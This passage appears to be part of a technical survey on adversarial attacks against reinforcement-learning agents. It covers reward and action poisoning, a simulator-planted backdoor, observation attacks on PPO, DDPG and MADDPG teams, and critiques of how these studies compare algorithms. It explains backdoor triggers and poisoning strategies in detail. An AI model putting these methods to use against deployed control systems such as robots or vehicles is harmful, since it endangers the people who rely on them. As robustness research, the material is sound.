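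As either attack succeeds, the agent learns to avoid the penalised actions, which leaves the attacker little to change. Xu and colleagues capped the share of corrupted steps at values between 0.5% and 20% and averaged ten runs per setting. The two attacks usually lowered the learned policy's performance substantially, whereas random penalties mostly left it close to normal. Neither attack was always more effective. Against DDPG on a running robot, for example, action evasion did much more damage than action inducing.

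These results show that reward poisoning can work with or without a replay buffer, but they don't show how long the damage lasts. Xu and colleagues scored each run by the best policy the agent found during training, so a run in which the policy improved early and collapsed later would still score well.

PPO may be open to an extra kind of poisoning because it trains on batches. In an earlier attack called VA2C-P, as Xu and colleagues describe it, the attacker sees a whole training batch before choosing which rewards to change. This suits learners that train on fresh batches, as PPO does, but not one that updates after every step. The attacker also has to know the learner's update rule. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports an attack that is about as efficient as VA2C-P and runs about 50 times faster. It steers the agent towards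 a policy the attacker chooses, and its victims include DDPG and PPO.

All of these victims were single agents. In a cooperative team with a shared reward, one false reward can mislead every learner at once. Choi, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report that small, well-targeted reward changes can degrade a cooperative policy that has already converged, including in controllers for shared taxi fleets. When a team learns from a fixed dataset instead of live play, the attacker can edit the rewards before training starts. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* finds that attacking the agents together can require much smaller changes to the rewards than attacking each one separately.

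### A backdoor planted by the simulator

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also compares a learner that has a replay buffer with one that does not. The attacker publishes a simulator that other people use for training. Such simulators often return only the next state, and the victim computes the rewards elsewhere, so the attacker cannot see or change them.

The attack, called Daze, works because random actions are bad in almost any task worth learning. The simulator occasionally shows the trigger, in 1% of steps in the continuous-action tests. If the agent responds with the attacker's target action, the simulator ignores that action and continues as if the agent had acted normally. If the agent does anything else, the simulator executes random actions for several steps, which lowers the agent's return. The agent therefore learns to respond to the trigger with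 the target action. In the continuous-action tests, the random actions took up a further 0.2 to 2.3% of training steps.

The backdoor carried over to real robots. In one test, a small wheeled robot learned to wait at a crossing until another robot had passed. When a plus-shaped piece of foam hung in its view, it accelerated into the other robot instead.

Rathbun and colleagues report that the backdoor worked better on TD3, which keeps a replay buffer, than on PPO. This fits the idea that reusing old records strengthens an attack, but they only theorise about the cause. The difference could come from TD3 using each record more often, or from the many other differences between the algorithms. The result also provides little evidence about what happens after an attacker leaves, because Daze runs throughout training and keeps adding poisoned steps at a similar rate for both algorithms.

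### What an attacker can force a team to learn

The experiments show that poisoning can work, and Liu and Lai's *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* examines when it is guaranteed to work and at what cost. The attacker sits between several agents and their environment, can change both actions and rewards, and wants every agent to follow a target policy π†. The loss is the number of times an agent deviates from π†. An attack counts as efficient and successful if its loss and cost both grow more slowly than the number of training steps T, so that the average loss and cost per step approach zero.

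This rules out interfering every time an agent follows π†, because the agents will eventually do so at almost every step. The attacker therefore has to leave the target behaviour and its true rewards mostly alone and make everything else look worse. Liu and Lai prove that in some games an attacker who can change only actions cannot do this efficiently. The same holds for an attacker who can change only rewards, as long as the false rewards must stay in the normal range of 0 to 1. (Without that restriction, the attacker could attach a huge penalty to every other action, but an operator would easily spot it.)

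The game from their experiments shows why. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, twice, and the attacker wants them always to defect. If both defect in the first round, each gets 0.2. They then move to a poor state with probability 0.9, where defecting together pays 0.1, or to a good state with probability 0.1, where it pays 0.9. Any other first choice reverses the two probabilities. Following the target is worth

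$$0.2+0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.38$$

to each agent.

An attacker who can change only rewards can reduce the first reward for cooperating only to 0. But cooperating also makes the good state likely, so it is still worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. An attacker who can change only actions can replace cooperation with the worst option, mutual defection. Cooperating then yields 0.38, the same as the target, so the agents have no reason to prefer the target.

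In the mixed attack, whenever an agent departs from the target policy, the attacker both replaces its action with the target action and sets its reward to 0. In the example, an agent that tries to cooperate now ends up in the poor state as often as before and loses the 0.2. Its choice is worth 0.18, compared with 0.38 for defecting. The attacker needs to know only the target policy, not the rules of the game. But the target policy must give every agent a positive reward in every state, because otherwise a reward of 0 is no punishment.

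The bounds on loss and cost follow from how well the agents learn. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned with the best fixed policy. Let R(T) be an upper limit on it, and let $R_{\min}$ be the smallest reward that the target policy pays. Under the mixed attack, every departure costs the agent at least $R_{\min}$, so it can't depart more than $R(T)/R_{\min}$ times. Each departure costs the attacker at most 2, one for the changed action and up to one for the changed reward. For m agents,

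$$\mathbb E[\text{loss}]\le\frac{m\,R(T)}{R_{\min}},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{cost}]\le\frac{2m\,R(T)}{R_{\min}}.$$

In an example with two agents, a million steps, a regret limit of 1,000 and a smallest target reward of 0.1, the agents depart from the target at most 20,000 times in two million decisions, and the attacker's total manipulation is at most 40,000. A team that learns faster has lower regret, so poisoning it takes less manipulation.

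An attacker who doesn't know which policy serves its purpose has to explore first. Against the V-learning algorithm, the attack's cost and loss then grow at most in proportion to K^(2/3), where K is the number of episodes. With 1,000 times as many episodes, both bounds are 100 times as high.

Attacks on actions or rewards alone still work in some games. The action-only attack works if every state has some joint action that is worse than the target for every agent. When any agent deviates from the target, the attacker imposes either the target or this worse joint action, and chooses the target with higher probability when more agents comply. With three agents, the probability of imposing the target is 5/6 if two comply and 2/3 if only one does, so each agent gains by complying whatever the others do. In Liu and Lai's simulation, when the target was always to defect, the mixed attack's cost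 flattened out while the other two attacks' costs kept rising steadily. With an easier target, all three flattened out.

These bounds don't carry over directly to DDPG, MADDPG or PPO. They require a limit on regret that holds in any such game, which these deep learning methods don't guarantee. The simulation used V-learning on a three-state game. Continuous actions also cause a problem because DDPG adds noise to its actions throughout training. The actions would almost never match the target exactly, so an attacker who required an exact match would have to intervene at nearly every step. A tolerance like the one Xu and colleagues use would avoid this, but the proof would then need a new argument.

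### Poisoning through shared estimates

In some distributed methods, each agent trains its own critic and regularly averages its estimates with those of its neighbours until they agree. An adversarial agent can also poison this process by sending false estimates, without changing any other agent's rewards or actions. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura et al., 2021) shows that a single adversarial agent can cause all the others to adopt policies that serve its own objective.

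A simplified calculation shows how one agent can outweigh the rest. Suppose three predators repeatedly replace their estimates of some quantity with the average of all three. Predators 1 and 2 are honest and start at 0, while predator 3 always reports 10 and never updates. Each round closes a third of the remaining gap, so after ten rounds the honest predators' estimates are about 9.8. Adding more honest predators would slow this down, but their estimates would still approach 10. In practice, honest predators also learn from their own rewards between rounds, which pulls their estimates back from 10, so predator 3 has the most influence when those learning steps are small.

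The usual forms of MADDPG and MAPPO don't average estimates in this way, so the attack doesn't apply to them. It would matter if an operator spread the training across robots that can't all be trusted.

### One bad car in traffic

The most direct evidence on poisoned teams of PPO-type learners comes from simulated driving. In *Locality-Based Action-Poisoning Attack against the Continuous Control of an Autonomous Driving Model*, An, Yang and Choi (2024) took over one car while the whole group was training. The simulations started with 30 cars at an intersection, 40 at a roundabout and 20 at a bottleneck. Cars earned 10 points for arriving, lost 10 for crashing or leaving the road, and earned smaller rewards along the way for driving safely and fast.

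The victims were three methods built on PPO, all of which use information about nearby cars. In CoPO, each car weighs its own advantage against that of its neighbours:

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{own}}\cos\varphi+A_i^{\text{neighbours}}\sin\varphi.$$

At φ = 0° the car maximises only its own reward, and at 90° it maximises only the rewards of the others. CoPO learns the distribution of φ during training. The second method is a version of IPPO that maximises the rewards of all the cars within a certain radius. The third, MFPO, uses the average behaviour of the neighbouring cars.

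The attacker needed no access to any network. Whenever the captured car detected more than four others within 10 metres, the attacker replaced its steering and acceleration in one of three ways. The random attack picked values from a grid. The "anti-correlated" attack took the average action of the neighbours and reversed it. The "human-like" attack imitated an erratic driver, using the angle θ between the car's velocity and its neighbours' velocity to set

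$$\text{steering}=\alpha\cos\theta,\qquad \text{acceleration}=\frac{\beta}{1+\cos\theta}.$$

An and colleagues write that this car accelerates more when its neighbours move the same way, but with a positive β, the formula gives the weakest acceleration in that case.

CoPO and IPPO trained for a million steps and MFPO for 800,000. The success rates at the end, in per cent, were:

| Method and road | No attack | Random | Anti-correlated | Human-like |
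|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoPO, intersection | 74.0 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 38.4 |
| CoPO, roundabout | 63.8 | 40.4 | 36.3 | 27.5 |
| CoPO, bottleneck | 65.6 | 18.5 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Modified IPPO, intersection | 66.3 | 40.0 | 27.7 | 70.0 |
| Modified IPPO, roundabout | 59.8 | 37.6 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Modified IPPO, bottleneck | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| MFPO, intersection | 70.9 | 70.8 | 50.5 | 71.8 |
| MFPO, roundabout | 56.0 | 45.3 | 43.9 | 53.0 |
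| MFPO, bottleneck | 17.9 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

CoPO suffered the largest loss, at the bottleneck, where the human-like attack cut its success rate by 96% (An and colleagues say about 97%). At the intersection, MFPO's success rate fell by about 29% under the anti-correlated attack, and the other two attacks made no real difference. IPPO did slightly better at the intersection under the human-like attack, with a success rate of 0.6998, than without an attack (0.6627).

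#### How much of this is poisoning?

An and colleagues give one figure per setting, without error bars or any mention of repeated training runs. IPPO's apparent gain of 3.7 points may only reflect variation between training runs, so losses of similar size elsewhere in the table are weak evidence that the attack did harm. For CoPO under the anti-correlated attack at the intersection, the rates of success, crashes and leaving the road add up to 111%, though each car should end in only one of these ways.

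CoPO's drop in success rate at the bottleneck is much harder to attribute to chance. Three different attacks each cut the rate by at least 47 points, although all three comparisons use the same unattacked run.

It is less clear that the cars learned to drive badly. The success rates appear to come from the training curves, which were recorded while the captured car was still on the road. That car may have been causing crashes during the measurements, especially in a narrow bottleneck. One car in 20 can lower the success rate by only 5 percentage points through its own failures, but it can also block or hit others. Testing the trained cars without the attack would separate the effect of poor learning from that of obstruction, but An and colleagues don't describe such a test.

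#### Does reliance on neighbours explain CoPO's losses?

An and colleagues conclude that CoPO was the most vulnerable of the three. They suggest that the captured car may have disturbed φ, the learned balance between a car's own interests and its neighbours'. More generally, they suggest that agents are easier to attack the more sensitive they are to those around them. This is plausible, because if a car's advantage includes what happens to its neighbours, one reckless car can make good decisions by many others look bad.

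The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because all three victims use information about their neighbours. An and colleagues left out the original, selfish IPPO because they believed the attack wouldn't affect it, but it would have been the natural control. They also report no values of φ. Training CoPO with φ held fixed at several values would show whether the losses grow as the cars pay more attention to one another.

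The ranking depends heavily on the bottleneck, where success rates without an attack were already so low (4.5% for IPPO and 17.9% for MFPO) that an attack could not reduce them much. At the intersection, where all three methods started at similar levels, the worst attack lowered the success rate by 38.6 points for IPPO and 35.6 for CoPO. The results are therefore weak evidence about which design is safer.

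### Backdoors in teams

An attacker planting a backdoor in a team of agents faces two problems that don't arise with a single agent. Only some of the agents may see the trigger, since each has its own observation. And if the attacker raises the shared reward to teach one agent a bad action, the other agents are also rewarded for whatever they were doing at the time.

MARNet, an early backdoor attack on cooperative teams, addresses both. When the trigger appears, MARNet replaces the actions of only the agents that can see it with the actions that a separately trained expert policy rates worst. It then adjusts the rewards to encourage these actions while limiting the effect on the rest of the team. Its victims included QMIX and COMA, an actor-critic method with a centralised critic and discrete actions.

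Zheng and colleagues tampered with only one agent in cooperative teams with discrete actions. According to An and colleagues' summary, the work contains two attacks. The "state noise pooling attack" is ordinary black-box poisoning, which alters the agent's observations during training. The "target action-poisoning attack" is a white-box backdoor, which changes the agent's actions and rewards so that a trigger later produces an action the attacker has chosen. In both cases, manipulating one agent lowered the whole team's performance.

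Once its trigger appears, an agent with such a backdoor acts as a compromised teammate, and the attacker no longer needs to intercept its commands. However, its teammates may cope better than a team that has never met a compromised teammate, because they trained alongside the agent while it was learning to misbehave. The attacker can reduce this advantage by showing the trigger only rarely during training, but then the agent gets less practice at misbehaving.

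## Do the networks and training method make one algorithm easier to attack?

A deployed DDPG, MADDPG or MAPPO agent runs only its actor network, but the training method can still affect how sharply the actor reacts to small changes in its observation and how much it relies on its teammates. The training method also determines what kind of critic an intruder would find in the training files.

### What the critic gives an attacker

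PPO's critic V(s), unlike those of DDPG and MADDPG, has no gradient with respect to actions. An attacker could search for the false observation s̃ with the lowest V(s̃), but the predator may still choose the right action when it receives that observation.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, measured how much this matters for single PPO agents controlling MuJoCo robots. Their maximal action difference (MAD) attack uses no critic and pushes the action as far as it can from the clean one. Their Robust Sarsa attack uses an action-value critic that the attacker trains. The average rewards over 50 episodes were:

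| Robot and budget | No attack | Random noise | Lowest V(s̃) | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, ε = 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid, ε = 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

Minimising V did not clearly worsen the performance of two of the three robots. MAD severely worsened the humanoid's performance but barely affected Walker2d, a two-legged walker. Robust Sarsa severely worsened the performance of all three.

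Robust Sarsa works because the victim's policy is frozen. Like Zhou and Liu, the attacker fits a SARSA critic to recorded play. The loss is

$$L=\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\approx a_i}\big(Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2.$$

The second sum penalises a critic whose estimate jumps when the action barely changes, since such jumps produce steep gradients that don't correspond to real losses. The attacker then lowers Q(s, μ(s + δ)), as against DDPG. PPO's lack of an action-value critic therefore protects it only from attackers who can't collect experience with rewards.

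DDPG's own critic is also less useful to an attacker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues report that a critic trained by the attacker sometimes works much better than the one trained with the actor. They also found that earlier attacks had evaluated Q at the perturbed state instead of the true one, and that correcting this made the attack more successful. SAJA makes the same substitution.

Other attacks on PPO avoid the problem of the missing gradient by choosing a harmful action first. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that targeted attacks on PPO agents were much stronger than untargeted ones. One targeted attack made Walker2d's reward negative by making it move in the wrong direction. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to choose how the action should change, then uses gradients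 to find an observation that causes that change. This attack was the strongest on PPO robots across a range of perturbation budgets.

Teams show the same pattern. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked six agents that together control simulated robot hands and must keep a safety cost low. With ε = 0.06 and up to three victims, neither random noise nor MAD raised the cost above zero for MAPPO-Lag, a version of MAPPO with a safety penalty. An attack guided by a cost critic $Q_c$ raised it to 18.6 with three victims. Their own attack reached 21.4 by solving

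$$\max_{a_{\mathcal M}}\ \min_{\nu}\ Q_c\big(s,a_{\mathcal M},a_{\mathcal U}+\nu\big)$$

to choose target actions $a_{\mathcal M}$ for the victims. Here $a_{\mathcal U}$ are the other agents' actions and ν is the best small correction those agents could make. The attack therefore looks for harm that the rest of the team can't easily undo.

### Pushing PPO's action distribution

An attacker without an action-value critic can try to move PPO's action distribution away from its clean form. Take one component of the action, with clean distribution N(μ, σ²) and perturbed distribution N(μ′, σ²). The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two densities over actions from the clean policy. Because the spreads are equal, the normalising constants cancel:

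$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb E_{a\sim N(\mu,\sigma^2)}\left[\frac{(a-\mu')^2-(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

The average of (a − μ)² is σ², and the average of (a − μ′)² is σ² + (μ − μ′)². So

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{(\mu-\mu')^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \nabla_\delta\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\mu'-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla_\delta\,\mu(o+\delta).$$

At δ = 0 the two means are equal and the gradient is zero, which is also the problem with the distance term in SAJA's loss. The attacker therefore has to start from a random point inside the budget, or add noise to the steps as Zhang and colleagues do.

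The random start also determines which way the action moves. Suppose μ = 2o₁ − o₂ near the current observation, and ε = 0.02. A start that slightly raises μ leads to δ = (0.02, −0.02), which raises μ by 0.06. A start that slightly lowers μ leads to δ = (−0.02, 0.02), which lowers it by 0.06. With σ = 0.1 the divergence is 0.18 in both cases, but one move may send the predator into an obstacle and the other safely around it. This could be why MAD had so little effect on Walker2d compared with Robust Sarsa, which distinguishes between the two moves.

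There is a theorem behind the approach, though a loose one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the strongest observation attack cannot lower a policy's value by more than α times the largest total variation distance between clean and perturbed action distributions. (That distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that don't overlap.) The constant is

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|r|.$$

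With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. But no attack can lower the value by more than 200 times the largest reward at this γ, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 1%.

### The distribution-based attack of 2025

Some attacks on stochastic actors draw one action from the clean policy and one from the perturbed policy, then push the two samples apart. Because the samples are noisy, they come out in the wrong order about 42% of the time when the perturbation has moved the mean by 0.3σ, and the next step then tends to undo the attack.

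Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, avoid this by comparing the whole distributions. Their attack, DAPGD, starts from a slightly noisy copy of the observation and takes sign-gradient steps that increase the Bhattacharyya distance,

$$D_B=-\ln\int\sqrt{\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}\,da,$$

which is zero when the distributions coincide and grows as their overlap shrinks.

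For two normal distributions with the same spread, the Bhattacharyya distance is (μ − μ′)²/(8σ²), a quarter of the KL divergence. A sign-gradient attack is unaffected by constant factors, so the two measures produce identical steps from the same start. The Bhattacharyya distance can therefore beat KL only if the policy's spread changes with the observation. Duan and colleagues found that it beat KL in one of their tasks, but they don't report whether their agents' spread varied.

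The victims were single agents driving a simulated car, trained with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that has the same kind of stochastic actor. With ε = 0.1 and 50 or 100 steps, DAPGD lowered the reward from 26.0 to 20.0 in a navigation task, from 42.1 to 33.4 in a circling task and from 9.1 to 5.4 in a button-pressing task. TPGD, an existing method based on KL divergence, was the best of the other attacks and lowered the rewards to 20.3, 33.8 and 6.5, respectively.

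Duan and colleagues summarise this as an 18.67% larger fall in reward than the best alternative. That figure is the average of 6.5%, 4.8% and 44.7%, and the button task's 44.7% accounts for most of it. In the navigation task, the gap is smaller than the reported variation between experiments. Using distributions at all produced a larger and more consistent gain. In the circling task, ordinary PGD on sampled actions left the reward at 40.9, while both distribution-based attacks brought it below 34.

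#### When the agent plays its mean action

A deployed PPO agent may take its mean action instead of sampling one. The actor is then deterministic, so the attacker can treat it like DDPG's. The spread σ no longer affects behaviour, but the KL objective still divides by σ². An attacker who keeps using this objective will concentrate on the action components that had the smallest spread in training, even if others matter more to the task.

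Sampling actions doesn't obviously protect the agent. Suppose that missing the best action by x lowers the agent's score by ½hx², and that the attack shifts the mean action by d from the best one. An agent that plays its mean loses ½hd². An agent that samples with variance σ² loses ½h(d² + σ²) on average, but it was already losing ½hσ² before the attack. The attack therefore lowers both agents' average scores by ½hd², and the sampling agent starts from a lower score.

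This calculation assumes small shifts and smooth losses of reward. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the attacker can make one state look like another. The policy that is best without an attacker then earns nothing, while one that acts at random still earns some reward. Randomness can help when an attacker could otherwise force the wrong action, but ordinary PPO does not train for that situation, and its actions usually become less random during training.

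### DDPG and PPO at equal budgets

Zhang and colleagues also attacked ordinary DDPG agents, which allows a rough comparison on the two robots where the budgets match. These are the rewards under the strongest attack they tried:

| Robot and budget | PPO, clean | PPO, attacked | DDPG, clean | DDPG, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, ε = 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 | 3,302 | 606 |
| Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 | 1,870 | 790 |

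DDPG lost a slightly larger share of its reward than PPO on Hopper (82% against 77%) and a much smaller share on Walker2d (58% against 80%). The Walker2d figures are weak evidence about robustness, because the DDPG agent walked badly even before the attack. Under attack, PPO still earned slightly more reward than DDPG on both robots. The DDPG figures come from the median agent of 11 training runs and the PPO figures from one agent per robot, so differences of this size could easily come from the choice of agent.

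Zhu and colleagues' results don't show a clear difference between training methods either. Two of the algorithms they attacked, MAPPO-Lag and MACPO, learn from fresh batches as PPO does, and the other two, WCMASAC and HASAC-Lag, reuse old experience as DDPG does. With three victims, the most damaging attack raised the safety cost by 21 for MAPPO-Lag, 19 for WCMASAC, 23 for HASAC-Lag and 64 for MACPO. Random noise raised MACPO's cost by almost as much, 63, so its weakness had little to do with gradients or critics. MACPO also had by far the highest cost without an attack, at 66.

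### MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO across 18 tasks

Li, Mao and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of the multi-agent algorithms in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025). They exposed teams trained with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO to the same 13 disturbances. HAPPO is a relative of MAPPO that updates the agents one after another. The tasks covered robot hands, swarms of small quadrotors, road traffic and voltage control in power grids, with up to 38 agents.

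Six disturbances altered observations with random noise, MAD or a learned attack. Each hit either every agent with ε = 0.1 or one agent with ε = 0.2. Six more replaced actions with random, worst-case or learned ones, usually with a probability of 10% when targeting every agent or 20% when targeting one. The last disturbance changed the environment, for instance the weight of an object. Li and colleagues measured robustness (the return during the disturbance) and resilience (the return after it stops and the team has to recover).

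The study's 82,620 experiments cover 5 random seeds, 18 tasks, 34 configurations and 27 test settings. That corresponds to 3,060 combinations of seed, task and configuration, each tested in 27 ways, so the study is large but did not involve training 82,620 separate teams.

Overall, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO did not differ significantly in robustness or resilience. MAPPO and HAPPO did better when observations changed, and MADDPG did better when actions changed.

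#### Was MADDPG really better against altered actions?

Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG copes with altered actions because it adds noise to its actions throughout training, so its agents have already learned to act under such disturbances. That is plausible, but the algorithms did not all face the same worst-case action attack. The attacker chose the action with the lowest Q when the algorithm had an action-value critic, as MADDPG does, and the action the policy was least likely to take when it had none, as with the PPO-based teams.

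If a policy's action distribution is bell-shaped, its least likely action is the one furthest from the mean, often an extreme push in some direction. MADDPG's critic was trained on few such actions, so its estimates of which is worst may be wrong. Some of MADDPG's apparent robustness could arise because the attack relies on an inaccurate critic. Training a Robust Sarsa critic for all three algorithms and using it in every attack would remove this difference.

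Both findings are harder to interpret because robustness is defined as the return a team earns under attack, not the amount it loses. A team that plays better without an attack can therefore count as more robust. Li and colleagues found that clean performance and robustness were closely correlated under mild disturbances and less so under severe ones.

#### Settings mattered as much as algorithms

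The study also varied 15 hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or network size. In 9 of the 18 tasks, these settings had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm. A higher learning rate for the critic than for the actor usually helped, and so did Leaky ReLU, an activation function whose slope is never zero.

Changing one setting could alter robustness by as much as 1,123%, but this figure makes the effect look larger than it is. It is a percentage of the gap between a team with default settings and an untrained one. When the default team has learned little, that gap is small, so ordinary changes produce very large percentages. The significance tests also appear to treat cooperation, robustness and resilience scores from the same setting as separate evidence, which would make the reported p-values too small.

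Victims called "MAPPO" can differ greatly depending on their training settings. On a six-part running robot with no attacker, MAPPO scored 19,273 with the advantage estimator that PPO normally uses and 6,629 without it. Because of such settings, the MAPPO victims in two papers may differ more from each other than MAPPO differs from MADDPG.

### Centralised and independent critics

Li and colleagues credit MAPPO's and HAPPO's better results under altered observations to their centralised critics. MADDPG has centralised critics too, so they cannot explain why it did worse. The PPO-based algorithms clip their policy updates to keep them small and receive a bonus for keeping their policies random, and more exploration improved their robustness in this study. Either the clipping or the bonus could be the cause, but the study did not test them separately.

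A centralised critic that takes actions as inputs can help an attacker who steals it. Suppose either of two predators can safely go left, but if both do, the prey escapes to the right. MADDPG's critic can represent this because it scores the joint action. Two independent DDPG critics each take only one predator's move as input, so the attacker can't use them to find the harmful combination. However, an attacker with enough recorded play could train a joint critic for either a MADDPG or a DDPG team.

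IPPO and MAPPO differ only in the critic's input, so comparing them is a clean test of whether that input affects the actors. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Robust Gymnasium*, using robots whose joints are controlled by different agents, and both algorithms performed worse under the same disruptions. However, the disruptions occurred during training, so the result shows how well the algorithms learn from unreliable data, not how vulnerable their trained actors are. DDPG and MADDPG are the equivalent pair for deterministic actors. Ma and colleagues attacked both, but they changed the prey's algorithm along with the predators', so any difference can't be attributed to the predators' algorithm alone.

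### Shared and separate actors

If the predators share one actor, an attacker may be able to reuse perturbations across them, since a change that fools one copy will fool another in a similar position. Separate actors could still become similar after training on the same task.

A shared policy can fail badly under attack. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), four agents sharing one PPO policy had to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid, and a small observation attack cut their worst-case success rate to 2.5%. The attack used ten PGD steps from a single random start, so a more thorough one might lower the rate further. The paper had no comparison team with separate actors, so the result cannot show that sharing the policy caused the failures.

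Li and colleagues compared shared and separate actors and found that sharing reduced cooperation, robustness and resilience on average. They argue that a shared policy is more vulnerable when other agents are disturbed. A simpler explanation is that many of their agents had different jobs, and one network had to learn them all. Without any attack, separate actors scored 28,280 on the six-part running robot and a shared actor scored 19,273. In a small StarCraft battle, where the units are alike, a shared actor scored 18.6 and separate actors scored 11.6. Sharing also helped in the traffic tasks, whose agents have similar roles, when Li and colleagues combined it with other good settings.

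### Recurrent and feed-forward networks

A recurrent actor keeps a memory between steps, so one false observation can influence many later actions, whereas a feed-forward actor uses each observation only for the current action. How much this matters depends on whether the errors keep pointing in the same direction.

In a simple memory, $h_t=0.9\,h_{t-1}+o_t$, a steady observation of 1 builds up to 10. If the attacker adds ε at every step, the error builds up to 10ε, which is the same fraction of the signal as in a single observation. Random errors of plus or minus ε partly cancel and build up to about 2.3ε. This memory therefore reduces random noise more than fourfold relative to the signal but gives no protection against a constant error.

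Real recurrent networks are not linear, but the example suggests that a recurrent team may appear robust in tests with random noise and still be vulnerable to an attacker who plans over several steps. MAD may also miss this weakness because it treats each step separately. In their 18 tasks, Li and colleagues found no general advantage for recurrent or feed-forward networks.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

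No published study seems to compare attacks on DDPG, MADDPG and PPO in the same task with the same budget. Li and colleagues did not test DDPG, and Zhang and colleagues did not test teams. SAJA's comparison of MADDPG with FACMAC has no PPO victim, and the drivers that An and colleagues poisoned all used PPO-based methods. Any ranking of the three algorithms therefore has to combine results from tests that are not alike.

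Four algorithms would make a better experiment than three:

| | Independent critic | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic actor, action-value critic, replay buffer | DDPG | MADDPG |
| Stochastic actor, state-value critic, fresh batches | IPPO | MAPPO |

Comparing the two columns would show the effect of centralising the critic. Comparing the rows would show whether the PPO family is easier to attack than the DDPG family, but not why, because the rows differ in several ways. Separating the effects of those differences would require testing more versions, such as PPO agents that play their mean action.

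The test would have to hold these things fixed:

- The task, the action space and the reward, with teams that score about equally well before the attack. If one algorithm learns faster, the tester can use an earlier saved version of its team.
- The size and type of the networks, whether the agents share an actor, and the effort spent on tuning each algorithm.
- The norm and the budget, applied to observations on the same scale. Many implementations rescale observations using statistics from their own training runs, so ε = 0.05 can mean different physical errors for two agents in the same task.
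- The attacker's knowledge. Every attacker should have the actor, and any critic it uses should come from the same procedure and the same amount of recorded play.
- The effort spent on the attack, including the number of steps and random starts. Each team should face several attacks and random noise at the full budget, and its score should be the worst result.

Comparing two algorithms would also require more than a few training runs. Suppose the loss caused by an attack varies between runs of the same algorithm with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A tester would then need about 35 trained teams per algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. With five teams per algorithm, the true difference would have to be roughly 27 points for the same chance of detection.

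## Are continuous actions easier to attack than discrete ones?

DDPG outputs continuous actions, QMIX outputs discrete ones, and PPO can do either, so an experiment that compares two algorithms often compares two kinds of action as well.

Suppose a policy computes z = 2s₁ − 3s₂ from two observed numbers, and the current observation is (0.3, 0.1), so z = 0.3. A continuous agent pushes with force tanh(z), which is always between −1 and 1. A discrete agent goes right if z is positive and left if negative. An attacker who may change each input by ε lowers s₁ and raises s₂, which lowers z by 5ε.

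| Budget ε | z | Continuous action | Discrete action |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.291 | right |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | right |
| 0.07 | −0.05 | −0.050 | left |

At an attack budget of 0.05, the continuous agent loses more than four-fifths of its push, while the discrete agent's action does not change. At 0.07, the discrete action reverses, while the continuous action changes by only another 0.1. The discrete agent would therefore look safer in a test at 0.05 but could look less safe at 0.07.

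### Budgets and accumulated errors

The discrete agent in the example switches actions once ε passes 0.3/5 = 0.06. This threshold varies between states, so over a whole episode the attack's effect grows gradually with ε instead of jumping at a single value. If z is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a budget of ε changes the action in a fraction 5ε of states, or 10% of them at ε = 0.02.

Those are the states where the agent was nearly indifferent. If going the wrong way costs c|z|, the average loss is

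$$\int_0^{5\varepsilon}c\,x\,dx=\tfrac12c\,(5\varepsilon)^2.$$

For a continuous agent at a smooth peak of reward with curvature h, a shift of about 5ε reduces reward by ½h(5ε)². Both losses grow with the square of the budget, so neither kind of action is inherently safer, and which one loses more depends on c and h, which vary by task. This simple model assumes that z reflects how much the choice of action matters, but a PPO actor may give one action a much higher probability where the choice hardly affects reward, and give several actions similar probabilities where it affects reward a great deal.

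The model also leaves out what happens after a mistake. At a budget of 0.05, the continuous agent pushes 0.24 too weakly at every step in such a state. If each step adds an error d and earlier errors persist unchanged, the total after 25 steps is 25d. The total stays below 2d if the agent corrects half of the existing error at each step, but reaches about 98d if the task magnifies the existing error by 10% per step, as might happen with an unbalanced robot.

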